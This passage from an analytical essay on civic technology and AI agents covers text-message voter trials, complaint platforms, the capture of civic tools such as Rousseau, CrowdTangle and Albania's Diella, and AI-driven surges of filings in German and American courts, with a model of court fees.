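Some trials did find effects. Three of the research teams also presented the information in public, where voters knew that their neighbours had heard it too. Good news then had a large effect and bad news did not, though most of the effect came from a single study. *SMS Texts on Corruption Help Ugandan Voters Hold Elected Councillors Accountable* (Buntaine, Jablonski and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in one of the Ugandan trials, texts about irregularities in local budgets influenced votes for councillors but not for the heads of districts.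 *Individualized text messages about public services fail to sway voters* reports that individually tailored texts about local public services did not change votes, although recipients said they valued them. An agent that privately sends each user a personalised account of what her council has done wrong would be using a method that has mostly failed to influence voters.

Another Ugandan trial tested complaints rather than votes. It evaluated U-Bridge, a service that let people in Arua, a poor rural district, send free, anonymous text messages to the local officials who run public services. For *Can Text Messages Improve Local Governance?*, Grossman, Platas and Rodden (2017) grouped 243 villages into 48 clusters around health centres and introduced the service in half of the clusters, chosen at random. Residents sent more than 11,000 messages (Reardon, *Does Information Technology Improve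 Public Service Delivery?*). After a year, officials were inspecting schools more often and schools had more supplies, but these gains faded in the second year. The estimated improvement in water services was fairly large but fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no consistent effect on health care.

Officials complained that many messages were too vague to act on or concerned matters outside their responsibility. Residents were unhappy with the replies and sent fewer messages over time. Social Impact (2017), the firm that conducted the evaluation, advised officials to treat each usable message as a case, keep it open until they had dealt with it, and then tell residents the result.

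An AI agent could make many of the vague messages more useful by asking which school was short of textbooks and for how long, finding out which official was responsible, and attaching a photograph. U-Bridge gives some reason to expect that better messages would lead to more repairs, because at least some officials acted on the messages they could use. But officials faced no consequences for leaving a good message unanswered, and an agent would not change that.

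### Tools that few people used

Many tools attracted few users. For *Civic tech tools that did not meet expectations*, Ostling interviewed six people who had worked on such tools in central and eastern Europe, the Balkans and Russia. She chose projects that had fallen short, so her interviews can suggest why tools fail but not how often. In Lithuania, the local branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International put a great deal of work into a website called Transparency Line but received only a handful of reports. A former staff member said that people already had other ways to report corruption, and that nobody had clearly told them what would happen after they used this one. A Ukrainian interviewee said that even the most active citizens lose heart when courts and police protect lawbreakers.

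People who expect no answer have good reason not to file a report. Filing is worthwhile when the chance that it leads to a repair, multiplied by the repair's value to the person reporting, exceeds the value of the time and effort it takes. On Chemi Kucha, a Georgian site for reporting street problems, officials fixed 4% of reported problems within a year. At that rate, if a repair is worth $20 to a resident, a report is worth 80 cents, hardly enough to justify 15 minutes on an online form. An agent that cut the effort to a few seconds would bring in many more reports, but the city would still leave 96% of the problems unfixed unless it also changed how it handled them.

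Poor design contributes as well. Luke Jordan founded Grassroot, a South African platform for community organising, and later wrote a guide for people with similar plans. Moeti's *How not to create a civic tech organization* reports that Jordan's first lesson is "don't build it". He wants organisers to find out first whether people are already trying to do what the tool is for and, if so, why they are not succeeding. He also warns against vanity metrics such as downloads, which are weak evidence that anyone uses an app or benefits from it. Research on civic groups in South Africa and Kenya found that most had done very little to understand their intended users before choosing a tool. The Conversation's *Technology can boost active citizenship* adds that they rarely tried a tool out first. The European Democracy Hub's *Civic tech in Africa* (2023) notes that many African projects exist in name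 only or vanish when their first funding ends.

An easy-to-use tool may not reach the people who need it most. An early experiment in Uganda suggested that marginalised people were readier to contact politicians by text message than through older channels. Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz (2020), in *Information Technology and Political Engagement*, repeated the idea nationwide and found no sign of this. Men were about 60% more likely than women to have heard of U-Bridge, according to Social Impact, and use was highest where staff had signed people up door to door.

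In *Transparency is Insufficient*, David Riveros Garcia argues that exposing corruption can leave people feeling more powerless, because they see how much money disappears and that nobody is punished for it. He led the development of FOCO, an interactive anti-corruption map that tracks about $360 million a year in funds for buildings and meals at all of Paraguay's public schools. His team could identify the misallocated money without leaving the office, but it still visits schools and organises students because officials respond to groups that might lose them votes. The worst-affected schools knew what was wrong but lacked the time and money to organise around it.

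He also argues that when a tool automates too much of the process, people assume that "someone" will do something and do nothing themselves. This applies directly to AI agents. An app for reporting a bad school, for example, lets parents avoid an awkward conversation with the head teacher, who might have given way. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measured effect, but it is consistent with the better results of platforms that combined software with work on the ground.

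### The case for constant online criticism

The internet may have affected government more through social media than through complaint platforms. In *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real* (2026), Patrick Dunleavy of the London School of Economics and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that officials now answer to a much larger and less organised body of critics on social media. They start from republican political theory, which holds that people are free only if nobody can dominate them, and that they must constantly watch those in power to stay free. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham imagined a "Public Opinion Tribunal" made up of everyone who takes an interest in public affairs. For most of history, such a tribunal was too expensive to be practical. Now almost anyone can film an official or check a government document with a language model, and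 find out within minutes whether others have had the same experience.

Dunleavy and Margetts compare posts to seeds, which a plant produces in vast numbers so that a few will grow. They accept that very few British online petitions attract enough signatures for a parliamentary debate, and that "almost nothing follows from that even so". Bentham also thought that officials would behave better if there was always a good chance that they were being watched. If he was right, response rates understate the benefit, because no platform records the bribes that officials decide not to ask for. Peixoto and Fox's figures therefore cannot be used to refute this argument.

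Dunleavy and Margetts's most recent example is Minneapolis, where federal immigration agents shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in early 2026. Government spokespeople called the victims domestic terrorists, but bystanders' videos contradicted them. In Dunleavy and Margetts's account, the resulting outcry forced immigration agents out of Minnesota and led to the Homeland Security Secretary losing her job, all within months. Few complaint platforms have achieved anything comparable.

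Legal accountability for the shootings has been much slower. Federal officials held back evidence from county prosecutors until July (Wermus, 2026, *Metro Surge shootings*). In mid-September, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the agents, and the question had become an issue in the election for county prosecutor (Sledge, 2026, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers*). On 1 October, *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026) described the investigations as "far from over". Pretti's parents were still asking the federal authorities to share evidence on 27 October (Keller and Thompson, 2026, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*). The videos could discredit a false official story by themselves, but a prosecution also needs files that the government holds and a prosecutor willing to bring charges.

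Minneapolis is also an unusually favourable case, with two deaths, clear video and national attention, whereas a problem like a misfiled payslip produces no compelling footage. Dunleavy and Margetts say that officials settle many small complaints almost immediately once people post them, but they give no figures. On most of the platforms that Peixoto and Fox studied, officials acted on fewer than one report in five. The two findings may both be right, because nearly all those platforms were in the global South, where some officials may have had less to fear from bad publicity. Dunleavy and Margetts think that online vigilance generally works well in well-functioning liberal democracies, though they also expect it to help in flawed democracies and, to a lesser extent, in authoritarian states such as China.

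### What an agent would need

An agent that files complaints needs to send them to a body that has to answer. For the tenant who was refused rent support, the agent should find the office legally required to decide her appeal, rather than post her story on a general complaints site. It should also find out the office's deadline and what form the evidence must take. Given what happened to the phone numbers in Punjab, the agent should keep its own proof of what it sent and when.

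The tenant and others in her position have to be able to see results. She needs to know whether her case is open and what the office has decided. If tenants agree to share their outcomes anonymously, an agent could show, for example, that the office has given forty-one of them the same wrong reason. The voter trials suggest that telling each tenant this privately would achieve little. It would be more useful to tell them all together, or to give the figures to a tenants' association that can put pressure on the office.

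The agent also needs somewhere to take the complaint if the office does not reply. In Kenya the water regulator could start legal action. The tenant might go to a tribunal, an ombudsman or a councillor who controls the office's budget. An agent can track the deadline and prepare the next filing the day it passes, which is the sort of work people give up on. If there is no such body, the agent should tell the tenant before she spends months waiting, because her best chance then is to organise with other tenants for a change in the rules.

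## How civic tools came under the control of those they were meant to check

Governments were involved in all the most responsive platforms in Peixoto and Fox's review. That involvement also gives a government influence over tools whose users may need to criticise the government. The danger is capture, in which a tool comes to serve its owner, funder or host, or the institution it was meant to check.

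### Capture and ordinary failure

Many civic tools close without anyone capturing them, which leaves their users worse off but gives nobody power over them. *Knowledge from failure* (Stempeck and Sifry, 2018) drew on a directory of roughly 800 civic tools and companies, of which about 50 had closed or no longer served their original purpose. Some, including a string of social networks for voters, had never attracted users. Others were games that their makers launched without a plan to maintain them. Sometimes the owner preferred another project, as when mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, closed its site Pledgebank. *What Does 'Failure' Mean in Civic Tech?* (Hamm, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) describes volunteers who give up as the workload grows, and research projects that end after three to five years and leave the community to cope alone.

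Capture can be hard to notice, because a captured tool may keep working and even attract more users. Identifying it requires checking who can change the code, holds the data, sets the rules and employs the staff, and whether they have used that control against the users. A change of control alone does not amount to capture. *What happened to Civic Tech in Africa?* (Iyer and Lemayian, 2024) counts absorption by a government as a success, which makes sense for a site where people renew a licence. But if the site recorded how long the licensing office kept people waiting, absorption would give that office control over the evidence of its own delays.

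### The operator takes control

The comedian Beppe Grillo and the digital entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio founded Italy's Five Star Movement in 2009 to let ordinary members direct their politicians. The party called its members of parliament "spokespersons". From 2016, party members could propose and amend laws, choose candidates and vote on party decisions through a platform named Rousseau (Giacomini, 2022, *To Be or Not to Be 'Rousseauian'*). After the party became the largest in parliament in 2018, these votes affected the whole country.

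An association under Casaleggio's son Davide, not the party, ran the platform, with money that the party's members of parliament had to pay out of their salaries. The association controlled the software, the staff and the members' data. According to Giacomini, observers regarded Davide Casaleggio as one of the party's leaders although he held no formal position in it. Privacy International's *The failures of the Five Star Movement's Rousseau* points out that party members could choose only between approved candidates.

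In 2019 Italy's data protection authority fined the Rousseau association €50,000. DLA Piper's *First GDPR fine issued in Italy* says the authority found that administrators shared accounts with wide privileges and could see data on members' political opinions, that the system did not record what they did, and that the measures to keep votes anonymous were inadequate. The authority concluded that the votes could be manipulated, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *M5S, 50mila euro di multa a Rousseau*. Without records of the administrators' actions, the association could not prove that nobody had manipulated the votes, though the authority's conclusion is not evidence that anyone did.

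The party broke with Rousseau in April 2021, as The Star's *Italy's 5-Star splits with web platform as it heads towards mainstream* (2021) reported. The party wanted its members to approve former prime minister Giuseppe Conte as its new leader, but for weeks it could not consult them because the association had the membership list. Davide Casaleggio said he would give the list only to the party's legitimate representative, and that it had none because the interim leader's term had lapsed.

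The data protection authority settled the matter in June. Santoro explains in *Italian privacy authority recognizes 5 Stars' control of Rousseau member data* that the authority treated the party as the "controller", which decides what the data are for, and the association as a "processor", which handles them on the controller's behalf. Under European law, a processor must return or delete the data when its work ends if the controller asks. The association had five days to comply and risked a fine of up to €10 million. It handed over the list, and the party moved its votes to Skyvote, a platform with fewer functions.

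The right to recover data therefore freed the party from its operator, but it did not give the members more control. The party's leaders now held the list and chose the supplier, and they had rewritten its statute to be more like a traditional party's. Members would have been in a stronger position if they could have contacted one another without going through the association or the leadership.

Dividing control of the keys would have addressed the problem of the shared accounts. Software can split the key to a ballot box or a database among five trustees, so that any three can open it together and any two cannot. Suppose that each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are corrupt is

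10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%,

compared with 10% for a single administrator. If one person picks all five trustees, however, their honesty is no longer independent, and the risk may be close to 10% again.

### The host government keeps the data

A government can disable a tool without taking it over. The Russian activists who scanned polling-station video kept control of their software, staff and methods, but once the government withheld the footage they had nothing to analyse, and publishing the code would not have helped.

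Keeping a record outside the institution's control helps. WhatDoTheyKnow, a mySociety website for freedom-of-information requests in Britain, creates a separate email address for each request and automatically publishes the public body's replies. Because mySociety runs the site and keeps the archive, a department cannot quietly delete an answer it regrets. The department can still refuse to answer, and mySociety then has to rely on the information regulator and the courts, like anyone else. But the site publishes refusals too, so the next person who asks can read them.

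### A buyer changes the tool's purpose

Localocracy, an American start-up, gave registered voters a place to debate local questions under their real names. ElectNext helped voters find candidates who shared their views. The Huffington Post bought Localocracy, and the petition company Change.org bought ElectNext. Stempeck and Sifry say that the buyers wanted the staff and that both tools then shut down. Each sale transferred control of the company's code, data, rules and team from its founders to the buyer, which had its own plans for the team.

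These are weak examples of capture, since neither buyer was an institution that the tools had been checking, but they show how easily a privately owned tool's purpose can change. Founders who want to prevent this can adopt a binding charter before anyone makes an offer. mySociety's legal form has a similar effect, because the trustees of a British charity must use its assets for its charitable purposes and may not sell it for their own profit. These protections apply to the purpose and don't keep any particular website open. mySociety closed PledgeBank, for example.

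Open code gives further protection because users can restart the tool without the buyer's consent. But Hamm and colleagues doubt that a public code repository is enough, because people and organisations willing to take on an abandoned project are hard to find. In Localocracy's case, the people who knew how to run the tool went to the buyer.

### A platform withdraws access

CrowdTangle showed which posts were spreading on Facebook and other social networks. It began as an independent company, but it depended on data from the platforms it tracked. Facebook bought it in 2016 and from then on controlled the code, the staff and the rules as well as the data. Facebook gave newsrooms and researchers free access to the tool, which they used to follow false stories and political propaganda.

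In 2020 New York Times reporter Kevin Roose began using CrowdTangle to publish daily lists of the Facebook links that got the most reactions. Right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook executives objected, fairly, that reactions were a poor measure of what most people saw, but the lists also embarrassed the company. It broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021. The company, by then renamed Meta, closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

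Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which improves on CrowdTangle by showing how many people viewed a post. But Meta decided who could use it to study the company. Researchers have to apply for access, and Meta limited eligibility to academic and non-profit institutions, which excluded most newsrooms.

Researchers who study Facebook need a legal right of access to its data, because a right to leave would not let them take other people's posts with them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached this duty by making access too burdensome. That was more than a year after CrowdTangle closed, and an election campaign can be over before a regulator acts. An AI agent that reads a platform on its user's behalf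 depends on the platform's permission in the same way.

### An institution adopts the tool for show

Sometimes an institution introduces a tool that looks like a check on its own conduct but cannot stop any of it. A government can fill an open-data portal with bus timetables, for example, and leave out its contracts. Iyer and Lemayian describe a government service that went online and counted as "paper-less", although many people could not use it. Traders with laptops set up outside the offices and charged these people for applications that were supposed to be free.

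Albania's Diella is a more ambitious case. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It began in January 2025 as a chatbot for public services on the government's website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and the world's first AI minister, and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

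Diella had no legal authority as a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that a presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning". Tirana Times notes that AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority. The government that Diella was supposed to keep honest therefore controlled its code, data, rules and staff from the beginning. By October 2025, the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and DW found no evidence that the system made real decisions.

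Prosecutors have since accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports charges against the agency's director and her deputy, and orders to seize more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that the director, who has since left the post, was still under investigation on 3 November. By then the Supreme Court had replaced her house arrest with orders to report to the police and not leave the country.

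Charter97 cites a December 2025 analysis by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who thought that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see which decisions they could have meant. When the government presented its new procurement model on 17 November 2026, Rama said that the government was now ready to start building the electronic system and that Diella was "preparing" to help with every stage. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the summary of the event by the government's Media and Information Agency, adds that humans will still make the decisions. The public broadcaster's headline nevertheless credited the presentation to "Minister Diella" (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

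Rama also pointed out that contracts awarded without open competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Diella did not exist for most of that period, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as changes in the law.

The planned system could still be useful because Diella would assemble each company's documents from more than 40 public registers, which would save bidders paperwork and might give officials fewer chances to ask for a bribe. But the main check on AKSHI so far has come from a special prosecution unit that Albania created in 2019. Koha quotes a European Union report that found the unit had produced good results against high-level corruption. Companies can also check AKSHI by appealing against unfair tenders, but IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened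 him with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

A published mandate can guard against a tool being adopted for show if it lists the decisions the tool can block or send back and names an outside auditor who can inspect the tool's code and records. The Albanian government has said that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. Until it does, outsiders can use a simpler test by asking for one example of a contract that an official wanted to award and Diella stopped.

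### Open projects and informal power

Decidim, which Barcelona's city council launched in 2016 for consultations and participatory budgets, combines several of these safeguards. The city started with code that Madrid had published for its own site, and later rewrote it. Decidim's licence lets anyone run and change the software, and requires anyone who offers a changed version online to share the changes with its users. A charter, the Social Contract, commits organisations that use Decidim to keep it open, protect participants' data and leave participants' proposals unaltered. In 2019 a democratically structured association took over responsibility for the code and the name from the city.

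This arrangement protects a city well against a supplier. If a contractor raises its prices or neglects the software, the city can take its data and hire another. Residents have less protection against the city, which runs its own copy, holds the data and decides what to do with the results. They can copy the code too, but without the council's participation their copy is only a discussion forum. The licence cannot enforce the charter either, because it lets people use the code without signing the charter.

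Openness also does not prevent a few people from gaining control. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together and in principle run as equals. As the wikis grew, a small group of early members tended to keep administrative powers and increasingly use them to restrict newcomers. In a software project, the equivalent group is the few programmers who understand the code well enough to approve changes. Others may copy the project and leave, but few could maintain the copy.

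Informal power of this kind is hard to remove because it does not come with a post. Davide Casaleggio, for example, held no post that Five Star's members could vote him out of. They could have demanded a named administrator with a fixed term and a log of everything that person did. An open project can also adopt such rules, but the people best placed to enforce them are often the people they would restrain.

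## Agents that pursue a person's claims, and how institutions answer them

The most modest job for an AI agent is to help people get what they are already legally entitled to. Administrative burden, meaning the learning, paperwork and stress involved in dealing with an institution, often stops them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help with government. It also collects cases in which officials or other observers say that AI has brought public offices more requests, or longer ones, than they can easily handle.

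### One appeal from start to finish

Schmitz and colleagues divide administrative burden into the standard categories of learning, compliance and psychological costs, and match each to something an agent can do. The tenant whose proof of income the housing office misfiled faces all three.

Her agent first finds out what she is entitled to. It might read the rules on rent support and find that she can ask for an emergency payment while her appeal is pending, an option the refusal letter left out. Then it checks her income, rent and household against the conditions. She no longer has to understand the rules before she knows whether they help her. If her income is over the limit, the agent should tell her before she spends weeks on a hopeless appeal.

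Gathering documents, drafting and filing are compliance costs. Once the agent has the claimant's payslips and the email she sent them with, the appeal can be a single page that states what she sent and when, which rule applies and what decision she wants. Filing can be harder than drafting, because a complicated login may stop the agent and it cannot attend an appointment in person. Whether the office must accept a filing from an agent is a separate legal question.

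After that the tenant waits, and the burden on her becomes mainly psychological. The agent follows up, takes the case to a tribunal if necessary, and contacts her only when she has something to decide. Because it has the whole file, she does not have to explain her case from the beginning to another stranger. She still has to confirm the facts, and she may have to speak at a hearing.

Few people seem to use AI for the whole sequence yet. In nearly all the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, a language model wrote the text and a person did everything else by hand. An eligibility check saves the office work by stopping some bad claims, and a payslip does so by settling an argument. Drafting is an unfortunate place to start because an easily produced draft without either only gives the office more to read.

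### 84 possible floods

Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web. To find examples, they had a language model search for candidates in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts, in each of 12 countries. It named 2,288 services.

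A service entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

- There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make requests cheaper.
- Officials or another good source had described a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

A human reviewer checked each case before accepting it. Fewer than one candidate in 25 qualified, which left 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

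In 87% of the cases, the cause was that AI had made text easy to produce. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Most users appeared to be acting in good faith, but in Brazil some people sought disability benefits with medical certificates faked using AI, and in the United States organised campaigns submitted mass challenges to voters' registrations.

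The dataset cannot show that AI caused any of these surges, as Schmitz and colleagues stress. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of those rises began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials may have been influenced by the same news about AI, and overworked offices can easily blame AI when letters get longer. The dataset also leaves out surges that nobody blamed on AI, so it may miss many real cases as well as include some false ones, and it cannot show how common flooding is.

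It is more useful as a record of what governments did. They responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. In 14 cases (17%) they added friction, such as fees, caps or identity checks. In 13 (15%) they redesigned part of the service, always in a small way. In 21 (25%) they introduced their own AI tools, mostly to handle a single step. These are shares of cases, so a country with several floods counts several times.

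Adding friction is the quickest of these responses. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like these to keep services from collapsing, as they did in earlier surges. But they worry about who gives up, because friction puts off poorer people and those less comfortable online more than others, and these are the people an agent could have helped most.

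### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and do not need a lawyer. They can ask for an urgent order when they cannot wait for a full judgment, for example because the rent is due.

Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of the state of Hesse's higher social court, records 20,330 new cases in the state's social courts in 2025, almost 20% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, the number was 46% higher than a year earlier. The court's president, Wilhelm Wolf, blames AI mainly for making each case more work. He attributes the rise in numbers primarily to a weak economy and the cost of living, and expects welfare reforms to increase it further. The rise also began from a low point. Cases about basic income support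 for jobseekers rose 42% in 2025 to 4,927, still below the 6,793 in 2016. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) records 9% more lawsuits in 2025, still fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021.

Urgent applications rose 47% nationwide in 2025, compared with 10% for ordinary lawsuits, according to a judges' journal cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). They rose 53% at Sozialgericht Duisburg, whose *Pressebericht 2025* attributes the jump largely to AI. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, warned in an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that the courts could become blocked. But nobody counts AI-written briefs, so the link to AI rests on judges' impressions, though well-informed ones.

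Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, describes the same surge from the claimants' side. Urgent cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, rose 125% in the first seven months of 2026. The study he reports on suggests growing hardship as one explanation. It also found that about a third of lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Among successful objections, the step before a lawsuit, 51% were due to mistakes or omissions by officials.

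Both explanations can be true. Someone who loses her income has a reason to go to court, and AI gives her a way to do it. Before AI, she would have turned to a lawyer, but under Germany's legal-advice scheme the state pays a lawyer only €42 for advising a claimant and €102 for representing her before an authority. The Hessian court considers the shortage of willing lawyers one reason claimants in benefit cases use AI so often.

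### Americans who sue without a lawyer

The American figures make it easier to separate AI from other causes, because they cover two decades and distinguish kinds of cases. Shah and Levy analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners for *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved people without lawyers. By 2025 the share was 16.8%, and the yearly number of these cases had grown from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. Cohen-Sasson found a similar rise in self-representation among plaintiffs in *The New Pro Se* (2026), and it remained after statistical adjustments.

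Shah and Levy's breakdown of the increase suggests that AI contributed to it. Almost all of the increase came from people suing without a lawyer, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and was very small in patent and securities fraud cases. An AI detector also flagged 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026, compared with 1% in 2023. Since everyone got access to the same models at once, Shah and Levy had no comparison group and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

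Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has risen, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Federal agencies that used to enforce consumer and civil rights law have retreated, leaving people to sue for themselves. Detectors also make mistakes, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal documents.

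The debt argument is weak because people sued over debts are defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. The retreat of federal enforcement may well explain part of the large increase in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in 2024. The detector wrongly flagged only one of about 800 complaints written before ChatGPT, which is a reasonable test on legal text. Georgetown's historical argument is more persuasive. Filings without a lawyer also rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, so the baseline was less steady than Shah and Levy suggest. AI probably accounts for much of the recent rise, but nobody can say how much.

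More people are going to court without a lawyer, but few of them win, as was true before AI. In *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy told MLex that such wins were still "very, very, very rare". Georgetown's response points to signs of improvement in Shah and Levy's own data, with slightly fewer losses and slightly more settlements, whereas Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of cases.

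### Invented citations and weak claims

Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. By April 2026 a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide in which courts had penalised someone over AI errors in their documents, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. Legal training does not reliably prevent these errors, since those penalised include lawyers.

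According to the Hessian court, claimants in benefit cases now send far longer, AI-written briefs, often with facts that don't match reality and references that don't lead to a source. Judges still have to read all of it. When they ask a question, the answer is often incomplete and comes in another long AI-written brief with new errors. The court also says that some claimants trust the AI's view of the law more than the court's. Die Sachsen News reported in *Bericht* (2026) that statements of claim in Saxony have run to as many as 300 pages.

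A valid claim can be badly presented. The tenant's appeal would be just as valid if an AI buried the payslip on page 180, but a hurried judge might miss the payslip. Court statistics do not show how many claims are weak, either. Claimants in Hesse won outright in only 10% of the lawsuits that judges decided in 2025, and partly in another 6%. But judges decided only 22% of the lawsuits that ended. The rest ended in other ways, including settlements, concessions by the authority and withdrawals, and an office that knows it is wrong has good reason to concede before a judge rules against it. The figures also do not separate claimants who used AI from those who did not.

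Better agents could fix much of this. An agent can look up every decision it cites and delete those it cannot find, and it can keep the appeal to a page. Telling a user that her case is weak is harder, because she may not want to hear it and a commercial provider may not want to disappoint her. The Hessian court values lawyers partly because they tell clients when a case is weak.

Companies can be tempted to oversell these agents. DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. A company that sells an agent as a substitute for a lawyer should have measured how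 its users' cases turn out.

### What a fee would do

German politicians want to slow the rise in AI-generated filings at social courts. At a meeting of the state justice ministers in November 2026, Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for social court cases, and a welfare association objected, Deutschlandfunk reported in *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). According to taz, the ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, with a "protective fee" as one possibility. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the idea as still under examination.

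The effect of a fee depends heavily on its design. Suppose a claim is worth 300 and has a 40% chance of success, so its expected value is 120. If preparing it takes 150 worth of time and effort, nobody files. If an agent cuts that cost to 20, filing brings an expected gain of 100. But a 300 claim with only a 10% chance of success also becomes worth filing, since its expected value is 30.

A flat fee of 110 stops both claims. If the court refunds the fee to claimants who win, the stronger claimant pays it only 60% of the time, or 66 on average. Her expected gain is 120 − 20 − 66 = 34, so she files. The weaker claimant would lose the fee 90% of the time and end up 89 worse off on average.

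| Situation | Gain with a 40% chance | Gain with a 10% chance | Lowest chance worth filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, no fee | −30 | −120 | 50% |
| Agent, no fee | 100 | 10 | 7% |
| Agent, flat fee of 110 | −10 | −100 | 43% |
| Agent, fee of 110 refunded on success | 34 | −89 | 32% |

The flat fee removes most of the agent's benefit to people. They again file only when their chances are close to even or better, as they did when they had to do everything by hand, except that the state now collects money from them. A refundable fee works more like the costly signals discussed with protest marches, because paying it makes more sense for someone with a good case.

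The refundable fee still excludes anyone who does not have 110 up front. A tenant behind on her rent may be unable to file even if she has a 90% chance of winning. The Hessian court points out that other German courts charge fees and grant legal aid to people who cannot pay. But most people suing over basic income support would presumably qualify for that aid, so the courts would have to process their aid applications as well as their cases. Charging people only if they lose would have the same expected cost as the refundable fee and require no money up front. But the state would then have to collect the charge from people who have very little, and the prospect of owing it might deter some who would have won.

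A refundable fee also depends on people knowing their chances. If an overconfident agent tells the claimant with a 10% chance of winning that he has a 60% chance, he expects to gain 116 and files. He will most likely lose both the case and the fee, and the court will have one more weak claim to decide. Success would also need a careful definition, because so many cases end without a judgment. For example, a claimant should get her money back if the authority gives in partway through.

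American experience suggests that filing fees alone may not prevent a surge in claims. Filing a federal civil case costs $405, and self-represented cases nearly doubled anyway. This evidence is weaker because judges can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it.

### Alternatives to friction

Offices can also make requests quicker to handle. In a June 2026 statement, the Neue Richtervereinigung, a German judges' association, suggested giving claimants simple, assisted online access to the social courts. The tenant could use a form to state which decision she is contesting, what the office got wrong and where her proof is. She would then have little room or need to submit 300 pages. The form would also help claimants who have no AI.

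However, Schmitz and colleagues note that large redesign projects need new laws and cooperation between agencies, and can take decades. They want governments to find out now which services are most exposed. They reason that these are the ones where a successful claim pays well and difficult paperwork used to keep people away, such as tax returns and court claims. They also recommend digital identity checks, which would let an office limit how many requests each person makes and fill in what the government already knows about them.

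The Hessian court would like AI to register cases, check claimants' income and assets, shorten long briefs to the essential facts and verify citations. Judges would still decide the cases. Checking citations seems safe, since a cited decision either exists or does not. Shortening briefs is riskier, because a summary that omits one sentence about a payslip can make the tenant lose her case without anyone noticing the omission. She should be able to see the summary and correct it before the judge relies on it.

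### Claims against companies

A company often profits from refusing a claim, so it gains when customers give up. American health insurance is a clear example. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed against fewer than 1% of the refusals and won 44% of those appeals, so fewer than five in every 1,000 refusals were reversed. Appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, where insurers reversed about four-fifths of the refusals of advance approval that patients contested in 2023.

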